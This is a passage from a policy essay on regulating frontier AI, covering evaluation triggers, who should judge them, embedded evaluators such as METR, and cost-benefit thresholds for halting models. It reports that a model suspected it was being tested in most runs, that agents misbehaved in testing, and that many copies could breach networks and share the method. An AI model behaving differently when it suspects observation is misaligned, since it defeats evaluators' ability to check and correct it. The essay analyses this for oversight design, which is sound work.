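All these triggers except computing power depend on the AI showing what it can do. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models before release, tested whether a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 behaved as intended. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in such a test, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

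A model that suspects a test may still do its best, so this is weaker evidence about what Mythos 5.2 can do than about how it would behave when nobody is checking. But it does make good behaviour in tests much less informative. If only the 4% of runs without suspicion count, ruling out a 1% rate of misbehaviour takes about 7,500 clean runs instead of about 300. Even that 4% may not be a fair sample, since a model can suspect a test without writing it down. AISI found that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, and in one recent case AI agents did not behave as intended during AISI's own testing.

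The British draft would partly remedy this by letting inspectors test a system without the company watching and forbid the company to keep the questions, so developers couldn't train the next model on them. Evidence from ordinary use is also harder to fake than a test result, at least while the AI can't tell which of its thousands of daily tasks somebody will review. This is one reason to prefer regular checks of a whole company, which METR considers much more promising than assessing one model when it goes on sale.

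Abilities that only appear when many copies work together cause a different mistake. METR runs each task six times, with the runs independent of one another, which is a good way to measure one agent and a poor way to measure a workforce. Suppose each copy of an AI has a 0.1% chance per day of finding a way into some network. A one-day test with 20 copies will find nothing 98% of the time. With 1,200 copies, the number that took part in the exchanges before the Hugging Face attack, the chance that at least one gets in is

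$$1 - 0.999^{1200} \approx 70\%$$

and that copy can tell the others. This doesn't even count tasks that no copy could do alone. Inspectors could test 10, 100 and 1,000 copies and see how quickly success rises. If it rises smoothly, they can estimate what a million would do. If it jumps, they can't, and they should then treat a company's total computing power as part of the trigger.

### Four kinds of judge

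For any trigger, someone has to decide whether an AI has reached it, and the choice of judge largely determines who has to prove what.

| Judge | What it decides | Burden of proof |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Whether work must stop for now | Officials need a reasonable belief, and the developer must then challenge the order |
| Criminal court | Whether someone should be punished | The prosecutor must prove guilt, with help from any presumption |
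| Expert panel | Whether a system has reached a defined level | Whoever brings the claim |
| Outside evaluators in companies | Nothing binding | Nobody |

A regulator can act fastest. Under the British draft bill, the regulator would be the home secretary, who could delegate most of the work to a public authority. The draft has no appeal process, so a company that disagreed would have to ask for judicial review, in which judges mostly consider whether a decision was lawful and reasonable, not whether it was correct. The home secretary also answers to Parliament for the police and MI5, the domestic intelligence service. Since the bill's definition depends on whether an AI can get past these authorities, the home secretary would be judging the weakness of his or her own services. An independent authority would be better placed to admit that weakness.

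Criminal courts are a poor choice for deciding how near an AI is to a limit, because they are slow and their strength is establishing what has already happened. The draft's presumption of substantial risk makes a conviction easier, but how much easier is uncertain. British courts have sometimes read such presumptions so that the defendant only has to produce some evidence against the presumed risk, and the prosecutor must then prove the risk beyond reasonable doubt. A trial would probably become a dispute between experts about whether an improvement was "meaningful".

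A standing panel of experts could settle that kind of question. In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft, one of its major investors, agreed to have an independent expert panel verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had built AGI. OpenAI had to share its revenue with Microsoft until the panel confirmed AGI. Their earlier contract reportedly tied AGI to about $100 billion in profits, which accountants could have measured but which are a poor measure of what an AI can do. The October announcement did not identify the panel's members or the test they would use. In April 2026, the companies changed the deal so that the payments run until 2030 whatever OpenAI's technology achieves. The panel thereby lost its main purpose without having publicly ruled on anything.

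The plan suited a contract better than it would suit a ban. OpenAI had a reason to declare AGI early, Microsoft had a reason to resist, and the panel would have heard both sides. Under a ban, no developer would declare that it had reached the limit. A panel would therefore need the power to open cases itself and demand evidence, and a budget that doesn't come from the companies.

Outside evaluators who work inside companies have the best view of the evidence. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access much like that of employees. It compared them to the examiners whom bank regulators station in large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These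 organisations publish independently within an agreed scope, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

METR's assessment of research at Anthropic shows how much redactions can matter. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had used its right to redact, and explain which findings depended on hidden information. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR also wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were very unsure about it. Outsiders can't weigh those interpretations without the evidence. Naam calls the redactions irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress soon.

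Anthropic's reason has some merit, because publishing a faster way to build AI would work against a ban. A law could solve this by requiring evaluators to send the unredacted report to the regulator. It would also need to give evaluators powers like those of bank examiners, because the comparison between the two is misleading at present. Bank examiners work for the government, the bank can't ask them to leave, and their agency can order changes, whereas METR's staff are at Anthropic by invitation. METR is also one of the evaluators at OpenAI, so a mistake in its methods could affect assessments of two leading companies at once.

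### The price of each mistake

Let $C$ be the cost of stopping a safe AI, $L$ the cost of allowing a dangerous one, and $p$ the probability that this AI is dangerous. Stopping it is the better choice when $pL$ is greater than $(1-p)C$, which means

$$p > \frac{C}{C+L}$$

If allowing a dangerous AI is 99 times as bad as stopping a safe one, officials should stop an AI once the probability that it is dangerous reaches 1%. Pausing a safe AI for six months does much less harm than banning it permanently, so a pause makes sense at a lower probability, and an inspection at a lower one still.

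Both downsides are hard to estimate. MIRI's researchers concede that their treaty would give up useful AI, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse. They accept this because they think even a 10% chance of human extinction far exceeds the risk people tolerate from nuclear plants or other technologies. Someone who puts the chance at one in a million, or expects AI to cure common diseases within a few years, could use the same formula and oppose the treaty.

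Most alarms will be false even with a good test, because dangerous models are rare. Suppose inspectors test 200 models a year, one of which is dangerous, and the test catches 95% of dangerous models but wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. It will flag about ten safe models for every dangerous one. Prison sentences or a permanent ban would be indefensible on that evidence. A proportionate response would be a pause while inspectors run a second, more expensive test.

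Political pressure will probably push judges towards permitting too much. Medicine regulators tend to be cautious because the victims of a wrongly approved drug can be identified, while the people who died waiting for a good one are hard to identify. With AI, people will notice a wrongful halt, because a company will complain about lost sales and a foreign rival will move ahead. A wrongful permission may look like a success until people have lost control of the AI. The statute should therefore state what happens when the evidence is inconclusive, instead of leaving the decision to whoever is under pressure at the time.

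By contrast, an emergency direction under the British draft lapses after at most six months unless the home secretary reviews it and gives Parliament reasons for renewing it. That is a sensible limit on a minister's power, but at the current pace measured by METR, the length of task AI can do grows about threefold in six months. By the time of the review, the developer may have a better reason to want the direction lifted, and competitors abroad may already be running a more capable system than the one that prompted it.
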